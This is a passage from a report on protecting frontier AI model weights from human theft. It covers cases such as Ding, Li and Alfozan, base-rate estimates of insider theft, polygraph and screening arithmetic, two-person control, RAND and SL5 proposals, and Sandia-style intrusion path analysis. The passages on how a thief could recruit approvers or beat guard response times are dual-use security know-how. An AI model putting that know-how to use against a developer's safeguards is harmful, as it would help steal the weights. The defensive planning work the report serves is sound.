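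The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. Until the courts decide, he belongs in a count of convicted trade-secret thieves but not in one of convicted economic spies. A planner who uses convictions to estimate how often states steal should expect the count to depend on which charges end in conviction, even when the conduct is the same.

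xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Li had joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* reports the allegation that he copied proprietary data on 25 July 2025, just after selling about $7 million of xAI stock and three days before resigning to join OpenAI. The company says its routine monitoring detected the copying 17 days later, on 11 August, and that Li admitted in writing to taking files, according to The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI*.

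A hearing on 2 September led to a temporary restraining order. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as theft of the company's "entire code base". The reported allegations concern code and confidential files and do not mention weights. This omission is weaker evidence that no weights were taken than a statement that the company had checked and found none missing.

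xAI then sued OpenAI, claiming that it had hired at least eight xAI employees and had enticed Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, to steal source code, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) reports. The court rejected the claim against OpenAI. The judge considered the new allegations to be about routine parts of hiring, such as asking candidates about past projects, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. That ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct, so it didn't settle whether either engineer took anything.

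In the newest case, OpenAI staff found an audio recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty.

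OpenAI believes the device had been in place for about two days, but prosecutors later said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September on his personal computer, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). If that is true, the recording went on for weeks before anyone noticed. Prosecutors also say he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no covert ties to its government. A magistrate judge released him on a $1 million bond, and in early December prosecutors were asking the court to revoke his release, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

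Of these cases, this is the only one with a direct company statement about weights. Associated Press' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or exfiltrated weights, source code or customer data. The company made the statement in mid-October, while the FBI was still investigating. Alfozan also fits both the insider and intruder categories, because he was an employee who allegedly entered a room he had no authority to use.

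### Whether anyone has stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. None of the cases above changes that, and no confirmed theft appears to have become public by early December 2026. The lack of public cases is weak evidence about how often theft happens, because companies have little reason to announce it and the secrecy that RAND's experts described would hide many state operations.

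Weights have leaked, however. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers copies of LLaMA, a family of language models, and about a week later someone posted the files for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. RAND's count of one irreversible leak, arguably two, probably refers to these events.

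In both events the developer had deliberately given the weights to outsiders, and somebody then passed them on. Nobody had to get the file out of the developer's own systems, so counting the two leaks as insider thefts would exaggerate the risk from a developer's staff. The leaks do show that sharing weights carries a risk. If the invented developer gave copies to ten partners with twenty authorised people each, 250 people would have access instead of fifty, and the developer would control the working conditions of only a fifth of them.

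### Which population to use

The AI cases are too few for a precise rate, but they allow a rough estimate. Suppose frontier AI developers employed an average of 10,000 people in relevant jobs from 2022 to 2026. This figure is illustrative, and the true one could be several times larger. With four engineers proven or alleged to have stolen over those 50,000 person-years, the rate would be 1 in 12,500 per year.

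| Population | Known cases | Person-years | Rate per person-year | Chance per year among fifty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who spied, 1990–2015 | 67 | 91 million (rough) | 1 in 1.4 million | 0.004% |
| US trade-secret defendants, 1996–2020 | 276 | 250 million (illustrative) | 1 in 900,000 | 0.006% |
| Thefts of weapons-usable nuclear material since the early 1990s | About 20 | 3 million (illustrative) | 1 in 150,000 | 0.03% |
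| Engineers at AI companies, 2022–2026 | 4 proven or alleged | 50,000 (illustrative) | 1 in 12,500 | 0.4% |

The highest rate is more than 100 times the lowest. Part of the difference is probably real, because AI companies hold unusually valuable secrets, and rivals and governments compete for their staff. Another part comes from how cases were counted. The AI row includes unproven claims from civil suits, which the trade-secret row leaves out. The AI period also begins in the year of the first known case, which inflates the rate by excluding earlier years with no known cases.

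The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only four known cases. If thefts occur independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average number of cases is about 1.1 to 10.2. The rate could then be as low as one theft per 46,000 person-years or as high as one per 4,900, even if the figure of 50,000 person-years were exactly right.

Among the older populations, trade-secret theft is the closest match for an employee who acts alone, and espionage is the closest for one recruited by a state. The AI cases seem the better starting point for estimating the rate, despite their small number, because the other populations include millions of people with access to little worth stealing. None of the four AI cases is known to have involved stolen weights, but most AI-company staff can't reach them. A thief takes what is within reach, which for the fifty people with access includes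 the weights.

A rate of 1 in 10,000 per person-year is therefore a reasonable first estimate for the invented developer. A more cautious planner could use 1 in 1,000, the rate the AI figure implies if only about one theft in twelve becomes known.

### From a rate to the developer's staff

If each of n people independently has a probability r of attempting theft in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year is 1 − (1 − r)^n.

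| People with access | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |

Limiting access to 50 people instead of 1,000 cuts the chance of insider theft by a factor of 19 at the lower rate and 13 at the higher one, so the size of the group matters a great deal even if the rate is quite uncertain. These factors assume that each of the 50 is no more likely to be targeted by recruiters than each of the 1,000 was. A foreign service that knows only 50 people can reach the weights may concentrate on them, which would cancel some of the gain.

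These are chances of an attempted theft. Known cases include some failures, but undiscovered cases are mostly successful thefts, so the base rate is between the rate of attempts and the rate of completed thefts. Treating it as a rate of attempts is simpler because the planner can then consider the defences separately.

### What a clean record proves

A developer might object that none of its own people has ever stolen anything. Suppose the fifty have worked there for four years without a known theft, which is 200 person-years. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no thefts would be (1 − p)^200. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out at the usual 95 per cent confidence:

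(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 200 person-years, the upper limit is 3/200, or 1.5 per cent per person-year. At that rate, there is about a 53 per cent chance that at least one of the fifty insiders will steal in the coming year.

The upper limit is the highest rate consistent with the record, and other populations suggest that the true rate is far lower, so the developer shouldn't expect a theft every other year. But four clean years are almost no evidence for a low estimate. A record this clean would occur 98 per cent of the time if the rate were 1 in 10,000 and 82 per cent if it were 1 in 1,000, so it barely helps to distinguish between them. To rule out anything above 1 in 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 clean person-years, or 600 years with the same fifty people.

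Pooling the industry's experience gives a lower limit. If a tenth of the 50,000 person-years in the AI estimate belonged to people who could reach weights, and none of them stole any, the upper limit falls to 3/5,000, or 0.06 per cent per person per year. Fifty people would then have at most a 3 per cent chance per year. This assumes that every theft would have been discovered and made public. If each theft had only an even chance of becoming public, the limit doubles, to almost 6 per cent per year for fifty people. State-backed thefts might be much less likely than that to become public, and the limit would then be too high to be reassuring.

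### How motive and recruitment change the rate

An average rate assumes that the risk is the same for all fifty people and in every year, and differences in motive are the main reason to adjust it. Money was a motive for 28 per cent of the recent spies in Herbig's study, down from 41 and 45 per cent in the two earlier groups, and 68 per cent received no payment. Divided loyalties came second at 22 per cent. High pay therefore probably protects an AI developer less than its managers might hope. Alfozan earned $385,000 a year and had received a $2.2 million equity grant, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The equity may have affected his timing. Prosecutors say that when a member of the Saudi royal family urged him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, he said he would leave only once his stock had vested.

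Grievances and new jobs tend to raise the risk of theft around departures. Ding allegedly downloaded his files less than two weeks before resigning, and Li copied his three days before, which fits CERT's findings. Suppose that half of all thefts happen in a person's last month and that 15 per cent of staff leave each year. An overall rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year then becomes 1 in 3,000 for each departure, plus 1 in 20,000 per person per year for thefts at any other time. In a normal year, seven or eight of the fifty leave, and their departures contribute about 0.25 percentage points of risk. If twenty left after a bad reorganisation, their departures would contribute almost 0.7 percentage points.

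Recruitment by foreign states changes the calculation more. In Herbig's recent group, 40 per cent were recruits rather than volunteers, and foreign intelligence services recruited 60 per cent of those, or about 24 per cent of the whole group. If foreign services pursued AI staff 100 times as hard as they pursue the average clearance holder, and recruitment rose in proportion, the espionage rate would increase about 25-fold, from 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 55,000. If, in addition, only one spy in ten were found, the rate would be about 1 in 5,500. Both multipliers are illustrative, but they show that the government record can be compatible with the much higher rate at AI companies.

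Coercion, like recruitment, can break the assumption that the fifty act independently. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a service targets the developer this year, that each person then has a 1 per cent chance of giving in, and that nobody steals otherwise. Each person's overall chance of attempting theft is 1 in 1,000, the same as in the cautious estimate above. The chance of at least one attempt is about 4 per cent, slightly below the 4.9 per cent for independent people. But if the service does target the developer, that chance is 39 per cent, and a second or third thief becomes much more likely.

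Under these assumptions, a planner with good reason to think that an intelligence service has already chosen the company should use the 39 per cent figure, because the long-run average would be badly misleading. If a foreign official offers money to one of the fifty, for example, the planner should raise the estimate for the other 49 as well.

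## Vetting, monitoring and two-person control

In the first estimate for the invented developer, each of its fifty people had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of attempting theft. Employers whose staff handle secrets or dangerous materials try to lower that chance, and to stop or detect the attempts that still occur. Their measures start before a person is hired and continue after the person leaves. The US government's long public record of using such measures includes several famous failures.

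### Background investigation

Applicants for a US security clearance fill in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which runs to more than 100 pages and asks about their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and police records. Investigators check the answers against official records and interview people who know the applicant. Officials then apply the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which cover 13 kinds of concern, from foreign influence to heavy drinking. The depth of the investigation depends on the job. Agencies use the Office of Personnel Management's *Position Designation System* (2017) to place national security posts at one of three levels, according to the damage their holders could do.

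A background investigation can expose a false identity, a hidden conviction or unpaid debts, and the prospect of one probably discourages some bad candidates from applying. Investigations are less useful for predicting who will steal. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers) cites a study in which 30 per cent of insiders who attacked critical computer systems had significant earlier violations, such as arrests for violence or fraud. Even a perfect search for such violations would have missed the other 70 per cent. Employers can also hire someone despite knowing about a violation. Police arrested the future navy spy John Walker for burgling a petrol station in 1955, and a judge let him choose between jail and the military.

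People also change after they are hired. Aldrich Ames had worked at the CIA for about two decades when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and began spying for Moscow three years later. An investigation at hiring could have found weaknesses in either man, but not a plan to spy, because neither had made one yet. A candidate planted by a foreign state plans to spy from the start, but the state can choose someone with a clean record.

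### Why screening for rare offenders produces false alarms

Some US agencies add a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of testing a workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies. The examiner can set a low threshold for failing someone, to catch most spies, or a high one, to fail few honest employees. The first two rows below are the Council's counts, and the other two follow from them.

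| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail, out of 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Honest employees who fail, out of 9,990 | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 1 in 201 | 1 in 21 |
| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

At the low threshold, 80 per cent of spies fail but only 16 per cent of honest employees do. The test still flags 200 honest people for every spy, because honest people outnumber spies by 999 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the general relationship:

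odds after a failed test = odds before × (share of spies who fail ÷ share of honest people who fail)

Here the ratio is 80 ÷ 16, or 5, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into 5 to 999. For the invented developer, a failed test would raise the chance that a person is a thief from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,000. On average, eight of the fifty would fail despite being honest. In the Council's example, the test would have to flag only eight honest employees, instead of 1,598, for half of the people who fail to be spies.

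With such a high threshold, the test flags very few employees, but passing it provides almost no reassurance. A randomly chosen employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy before the test and a 1 in 1,245 chance after passing it. The test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of the workforce correctly, but declaring everyone honest would be correct for 99.9 per cent.

Real polygraph screening is probably worse than this. The National Research Council assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning a 90% chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, and it considered that figure higher than the evidence supports. All 57 studies behind its accuracy estimates concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Screening uses broad questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed secrets, which even an honest person may be unsure how to answer.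 The Council called the overall evidence "scanty and scientifically weak" and warned that well-trained spies might defeat the test. Ames passed two polygraph tests while working for Moscow.

The Council did think that polygraphs probably deter some violations and prompt some confessions, because both effects depend only on people believing the test works. But that belief is dangerous if it leads managers to relax other precautions. Congress directed the Department of Energy to take the Council's report into account when revising its polygraph programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). The 2017 guidelines also bar agencies from denying or revoking a clearance solely because of how an examiner reads the charts, according to ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Must Clarify Polygraph Policy* (2018).

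US law bars most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs, but the same arithmetic applies to personality questionnaires and to software that gives each employee a risk score. A vendor's claim of "95 per cent accuracy" tells the developer very little unless the vendor also states how many honest people the product flags.

### Access agreements and continuous vetting

Before seeing anything sensitive, a new employee signs an access agreement. It sets out the rules, records the employee's consent to monitoring and gives the employer terms it can enforce without proving theft. For example, if the agreement requires employees to report foreign contacts, an engineer who hides meetings with a foreign official has broken it, even if nobody can show that the engineer took a file. RAND reports that having employees sign a statement about the consequences of a breach appears to increase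 awareness and compliance. The agreement doesn't detect theft by itself, and it doesn't screen out people who have already decided to steal, because they will sign it too. Harsh penalties can also backfire by making employees who are being threatened too frightened to report it.

Vetting continues after hiring. The US government used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearances about every five years, so a problem that began at a random time went unexamined for 2.5 years on average. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, replaces these periodic reviews with automated checks of criminal, financial and other records, which can produce an alert soon after an arrest or a default. The new checks are faster, but they only detect problems that leave a record. Ames spied partly to escape financial stress and then paid $540,000 in cash for a house, so a check that looked only for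 unpaid debts would have rated him a lower risk after he began spying.

The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program goes further for people who work with nuclear weapons or large quantities of weapons-usable material. These workers must recertify every year, which involves a supervisor's review, a medical and psychological assessment, a security review, and random drug and alcohol tests. A supervisor who doubts someone's reliability must take that person off the work immediately while others investigate. False alarms are more tolerable because removal is temporary, provided that honest people get their jobs back quickly and with clean records.

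When theft is rare, a clean record is weak evidence that such a programme prevents it. Even a programme that prevented every theft among 10,000 people would have to run for about three years before its record could rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a rate of one theft per 10,000 people per year.

### Watching for warning signs

Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks a huge collection of classified documents in 2010. President Obama then ordered federal agencies that handle classified information to set up insider threat programmes, and the National Insider Threat Task Force wrote minimum standards for them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a summary of the requirements by NIST, the US standards institute. Each agency has to put a senior official in charge, monitor individual activity on classified computers, train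 its staff and assess its own programme. It also has to combine technical alerts with information from other offices, such as human resources, because the important sign may be in a supervisor's notes.

Shaw and Sellers offer a way to interpret such signs. Their critical-path model describes how a troubled employee becomes a dangerous one, in roughly this order:

1. The person has predispositions, such as a psychiatric condition or addiction that affects judgement, a history of breaking rules, or ties to an adversary.
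2. Stress at work, at home or over money puts pressure on those weaknesses.
3. The person's behaviour becomes worrying, for example through quarrels, security violations or unreported travel.
4. The organisation ignores the behaviour or responds in a way that makes things worse.

Risk grows as the factors accumulate, but it can fall if a manager intervenes well. Very few employees show all four factors, and some who do never commit a hostile act.

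The supporting figures describe only offenders. Of 24 convicted US spies in a 2010 study, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. A study from the same year found that 92 per cent of insiders who gave a foreign government controlled or classified information had first experienced at least one negative event at work, such as a poor review or an interpersonal problem. In another finding, 80 per cent of offenders had come to their organisation's attention through worrying behaviour, including lateness and arguments. Most honest employees have also had a bad review or a difficult colleague at some point, so the 92 per cent figure may be almost useless for predicting who will spy.

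Suppose that 80 per cent of future thieves and 10 per cent of honest staff show worrying behaviour. The second figure is illustrative and, unlike the first, can't be drawn from the case studies. By Bayes' rule, the estimated chance of theft for a person who shows such behaviour then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,250. An increase of this size justifies talking to the employee but hardly justifies accusing them.

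The model's validation is mostly retrospective. CREST, a British centre for security research, published an account of how practitioners and researchers developed the model over 20 years. Mark Lenzenweger and Shaw summarized it in 2022 in the first issue of CITRAP, a journal of insider-threat research. Analysts accept the model largely because it fits what they have seen in the field. A stronger test would be to score a whole workforce in advance and then see who offends. If 1 in 10,000 employees offends each year, researchers would have to follow 10,000 people for a decade to observe about ten offenders, and no published study seems to have done this.

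The model is therefore a better guide to helping a troubled employee than to ranking the fifty by risk. Its last element is the most useful to an employer, because managers control their own response. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and attacked the company's systems several years later. He said security staff had humiliated him when they handled his case.

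### Monitoring the systems that hold the weights

Computer monitoring has equally few real thieves to find, but its false alarms do much less harm. If a rule for unusual copying wrongly flags each of the fifty on one working day in 1,000, it produces 12 or 13 false alarms in a year of 250 working days. A real attempt occurs about once in 200 years, so even if the rule never missed one, only about one alarm in 2,500 would be genuine.

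This ratio is worse than the polygraph's, but it is manageable because an analyst can check whether a file moved and whether the person had a reason to move it. The Council noted that medical screening often has an accurate follow-up test for people who screen positive, while the polygraph has none. For alerts from system logs, the analyst's check is close to such a test. If the developer applied the same rule to 5,000 employees, it would have about 1,250 false alarms a year, and analysts might start closing them without checking them.

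Monitoring also has to be fast. Google took about 18 months to question Linwei Ding, and xAI took 17 days to notice Xuechen Li's alleged copying. That might be fast enough to build a court case, but the weights would already be gone. Reviewing logs after a theft protects the weights only if the prospect of review deters the thief, or if the review leads to recovery before anyone makes another copy.

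### Why people ignore warnings

Hanssen broke into a supervisor's computer at the FBI and claimed he was demonstrating weak security. His superiors accepted the explanation. He had spied on and off for more than two decades when the bureau arrested him in 2001. It had identified him with help from a file it bought from a Russian source.

Jack Teixeira held a top secret clearance as a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, and posted classified documents in an online chat group. Colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job. Superiors warned him more than once before his arrest in 2023, but Air Force investigators found that some members of his unit had failed to tell security officials what they knew. People already had enough information to remove his access, though more monitoring of his computer might also have helped.

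RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40 per cent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Shaw and Sellers give a figure of 80 per cent, and the difference may be because the two studies covered different offences and counted different behaviour. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a developer worried about copying. At that rate, colleagues would miss most thieves even if they reported everything they noticed.

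In their guide to insider threats, Bunn and Sagan draw ten lessons from failures at nuclear sites and elsewhere, mostly about the dangers of complacency. Managers assume that serious insider problems happen only at other organisations, that background checks have dealt with them, or that somebody will act on a warning sign. They also assume that staff follow the rules, although people routinely prop open doors and share passwords when the rules slow them down. Bunn and Sagan advise against relying on any single measure, because an insider may know exactly how it works.

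Vetting, behavioural reports and computer monitoring don't fail independently if the same overworked manager has to act on all three. A planner who multiplies their small failure rates would then get an unjustifiably low estimate of the chance that all three fail.

### Two-person control

Under two-person control, nobody can perform a sensitive act or be in a sensitive room without a second authorised person. Unlike vetting, it doesn't require anyone to identify the thief in advance. It can stop an engineer who suddenly becomes disgruntled, as long as the second person is honest and paying attention.

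The simplest calculation makes it look almost perfect. If each of two people has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of attempting theft, independently of the other, both do so in the same year with probability

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

But thieves can recruit. If one of them turns dishonest and has a 5 per cent chance of winning over the other, the probability is

1/10,000 × 1/20 = 1 in 200,000

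This is 500 times higher, and it counts only plots that one particular member of the pair starts. If either can start one, the chance roughly doubles to 1 in 100,000. The 5 per cent figure is illustrative, but the result depends on it far more than on the chance that both members independently decide to steal. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of persuasion would make a plot started by one particular member ten times as likely as two independent decisions to steal.

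When there are fifty people, the thief can also choose which of them to approach. The next table assumes that every offender would succeed alone and that any two of the fifty can authorise a copy.

| Situation, with illustrative figures | Chance per year that a plot goes ahead |
|---|---|
| No two-person control | 1 in 200 |
| The thief approaches one colleague, with a 5% chance of success | 1 in 4,000 |
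| The thief can approach up to five, and nobody reports it | 1 in 890 |
| The thief can approach up to five, and half of those who refuse report it | 1 in 2,200 |

Two-person control cuts the risk by a factor of about 20 if the thief asks only one colleague to help, but by less than 5 if the thief can safely ask five. A culture of reporting such requests restores much of the lost protection, which is a good reason to treat training and easy reporting as part of two-person control, and to thank people who raise false alarms in good faith.

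An intelligence service can recruit both people separately, so neither has to persuade the other. In the earlier example, each of the fifty people had a 1 per cent chance of giving in to a service that targeted the developer. The chance that at least one gives in is about 39 per cent, and the chance that at least two do is about 9 per cent. Two-person control would therefore reduce the chance of a usable recruitment by a factor of only about four, although the service would still have to get its two recruits into the same authorisation.

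Rotating duties helps with that last step. If the system picks the approver at random from the other 49 people, a thief with one accomplice has about a 2 per cent chance of getting the right person. The thief might cancel and resubmit requests until the accomplice comes up, so the system should limit repeats and alert someone to them. Bunn and Sagan warn against assuming that conspiracies are impossible. Their examples include the 1984 killing of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her own bodyguards.

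Inattention is probably a more common failure than collusion. An approver who sees dozens of routine requests a day may approve them all without checking, or may not understand a request well enough to see what is wrong with it. If the approver misses half of all malicious requests, a lone thief succeeds half the time, and the calculation about collusion hardly matters. The control also fails if someone can bypass it. Edward Snowden, who copied a large number of documents from the US National Security Agency in 2012 and 2013, was a contractor working as a system administrator with unusually broad access. After he went public, the agency said it would introduce a two-person rule for administrators.

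There is little direct evidence of how much the two-person rule reduces theft. Nuclear weapons units have used it for decades, but they combine it with guards, vetting and locks, so nobody can tell how many thefts the rule itself prevented. A developer can at least test whether approvers are paying attention by submitting harmless but improper requests and counting how many get through. If approvers stop 18 out of 20, the planner has a measured value for one part of the estimate, which most of these safeguards don't provide.

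### Departure

When an employee leaves, the employer normally cancels their accounts and passes, collects their devices and reminds them of the duties that continue after employment. These steps stop misuse by former staff, but they come too late for many thefts. Ding and Li both allegedly took files shortly before they resigned, so ending their access on the day they resigned would not have stopped either of them.

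The developer therefore needs to review what a departing staff member did before giving notice, within hours if that person could reach the weights. It can also end a custodian's access to the weights when it learns that they are thinking of leaving. It should do this routinely and without suspicion, because staff who expect punishment will keep their plans secret.

Dismissals need more care. Shaw and Sellers cite a study in which dismissed employees carried out more than 80 per cent of sabotage incidents against critical computer systems. The share for theft may be quite different, but the finding supports ending an employee's access before the dismissal meeting and treating them decently during it.

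### What RAND and the SL5 Task Force propose

RAND's insider measures start at SL3. All employees get background checks, and those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and several, including a senior executive, must approve each authorised copy of the full weights. RAND also suggests limiting direct access to the weights on an isolated network to 50 people, and the ability to copy them to 20. The invented developer gives 50 people direct access, which is exactly the first limit. If all 50 can make copies, reducing that number to 20 would lower the yearly chance of an attempt by someone with copying rights from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent.

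At SL4, RAND recommends a programme comparable to the federal insider threat policy for all staff with internal access. People with direct access to the weights would be subject to something like the US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which is related to the Energy Department's scheme. RAND also recommends occasional integrity tests, although it says it is unclear how well they predict misconduct. Staff would have a way to report suspicions outside the company in case a senior executive is involved. At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone. Executives and people with sensitive access would also get physical protection and counterintelligence support, which makes coercion harder.

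In a March 2026 draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and government specialists, Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels. These range from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for the custodians of the weights.

| Level | Vetting | Main additions to the access agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form | Standard confidentiality terms and acceptance of monitoring |
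| SenL-3 | Background disclosure form | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form plus verified interviews with the person and references | Travel notification, acceptance of dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | Form plus verified interviews with the person and references | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after employment |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's but limited to sources that a private company may lawfully consult. Staff are rescreened every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if monitoring raises a concern or they move to a more sensitive job. If a problem arises at a random time, the next scheduled check is on average nine months away at SenL-1 and 6.5 months away at SenL-5, a surprisingly small difference. RAND's six-monthly screening at SL3 would reduce the average to three months,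 although SL3 is meant to stop much weaker attackers.

The draft is stricter about two-person control. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in every dual authorisation involving the weights. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Vendors and SenL-4 employees need a SenL-5 escort, and someone must log everything they do.

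Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against the most capable states. A company can't search classified intelligence files for an applicant's name. Lying on the real SF-86 is also a federal crime, while an applicant who lies to an employer may lose only the job. They suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers, and they list this among the draft's open questions. Until that changes, a planner should assume that private vetting does little to reduce the chance that a state has planted someone among the fifty. It may still lower the rate for people with ordinary criminal or financial problems.

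### Objections and replies

Privacy and employment law limit what a company may do. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the monitoring they want is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict rules on background reports and biometric data. California also bars most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so some post-employment restrictions would be hard to enforce there. Developers can avoid part of the problem by monitoring the weights more closely than the employees. Logging every command that accesses the weights is easier to justify than recording employees' private messages, and probably more useful, but it won't reveal that an employee has been recruited before the first theft attempt.

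Stricter vetting could also drive away foreign-born researchers, on whom US AI companies depend. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues against excluding them and recommends technology control plans, which companies in other sectors already use to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology. These plans include vetting, but their purpose is to let people keep working. Even if some background tripled a person's risk from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, banning everyone with that background would exclude more than 3,300 honest people for each thief. Ames, Hanssen, Snowden and Teixeira were all American citizens by birth. Some staff are more exposed to pressure because their relatives live within reach of a coercive government, but they may need help more than suspicion, so supporting them is a more reasonable response.

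Many researchers worry that secrecy and supervision would damage the open culture that makes their work possible. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about this, and the most controversial measures were those that would significantly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. RAND proposes giving most researchers restricted tools that let them experiment with a model but not copy it. The stricter rules would apply to a few dozen custodians. This seems sensible for routine work, but some research needs direct access to the weights, and the people doing it would bear most of the burden.

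The objection about whistleblowing is harder to answer. An employee who thinks the company is hiding a danger may be angry with management, collect documents and contact outsiders, all of which can look like warning signs of theft. A monitoring team that reports to the executives the employee wants to expose has the means and a motive to treat that person as a threat. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but legal protection after the event may not reassure someone who knows the company reads the logs.

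Separate and confidential reporting channels would help, along with a rule that security staff may not investigate who used them. The developer can also design its alarms to detect the movement of weights, since a person reporting a safety problem almost never needs to take a 2-terabyte file. These limits also benefit security, because two-person control depends on colleagues reporting suspicious approaches, and they are less likely to do so if they have seen the company punish people for speaking up.

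## Calculating whether a physical intrusion would be stopped

Vetting and two-person control deal with people who already have permission to reach the weights. For strangers who break into the data centre, engineers have a method for calculating how likely they are to get past the fences, doors and guards. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed the method in the 1970s for sites that hold nuclear material. Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* later helped spread it to other industries.

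The method treats an alarm as useful only if it comes early enough for guards to stop the theft. A camera that first detects thieves on their way out may help the police, but it doesn't prevent the theft. A strong door without an alarm slows the thieves but doesn't alert the guards.

### Drawing the paths

A planner first divides the site into areas, from the street to the server rack, and lists every way through each boundary, including doors, walls and ducts. A path is one way through each boundary in turn. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, Rodriguez and Snell, 2007), the material for a Sandia training course, includes a diagram of a simple facility with two ways through the outer boundary, three through each of the next two, and two through each of the last two, which makes 72 paths in. Thieves also have to get out, possibly by another route, so a theft has 72², or 5,184,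 possible paths in and out. Planners therefore use software for all but the smallest buildings.

For each obstacle, the planner estimates how likely the site is to detect the intruders there and how long the obstacle delays them. Both numbers depend on the intruders' skill, equipment and tactics. Planners take the skill and equipment from the design basis threat, the written description of the attackers a site must defeat. In one of the course's examples, intruders need 84 seconds to force a door but only 20 seconds to get through it with a stolen pass, and the assumed chance of detecting them changes from 0.6 to 0.9.

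The planner also needs the guards' response time. It starts when a sensor goes off and ends when enough guards are in position to stop the intruders, so it includes the time someone takes to check that the alarm is real.

### A worked path

The table describes one path into the invented developer's data centre, with illustrative numbers.

| Obstacle | Chance of detection | Time intruders still need after detection |
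|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 400 seconds |
| Door | 0.8 | 340 seconds |
| Cage around the servers | 0.9 | 120 seconds |

The probability of interruption is the chance that guards reach the intruders before they finish. If the guards need 300 seconds, an alarm at the fence leaves them 100 seconds to spare and an alarm at the door leaves 40. An alarm at the cage comes three minutes too late. The door is then the critical detection point, which is the last place where detection still helps. The intruders avoid interruption only if the site misses them at both the fence and the door:

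P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.90

If the guards need 360 seconds to respond, the door alarm also comes too late, and the probability of stopping the intruders drops to 0.50. The chance of detecting them somewhere on the path is 0.99 in both cases, so a security vendor could accurately quote a 0.99 detection probability for a site that stops only half of its intruders.

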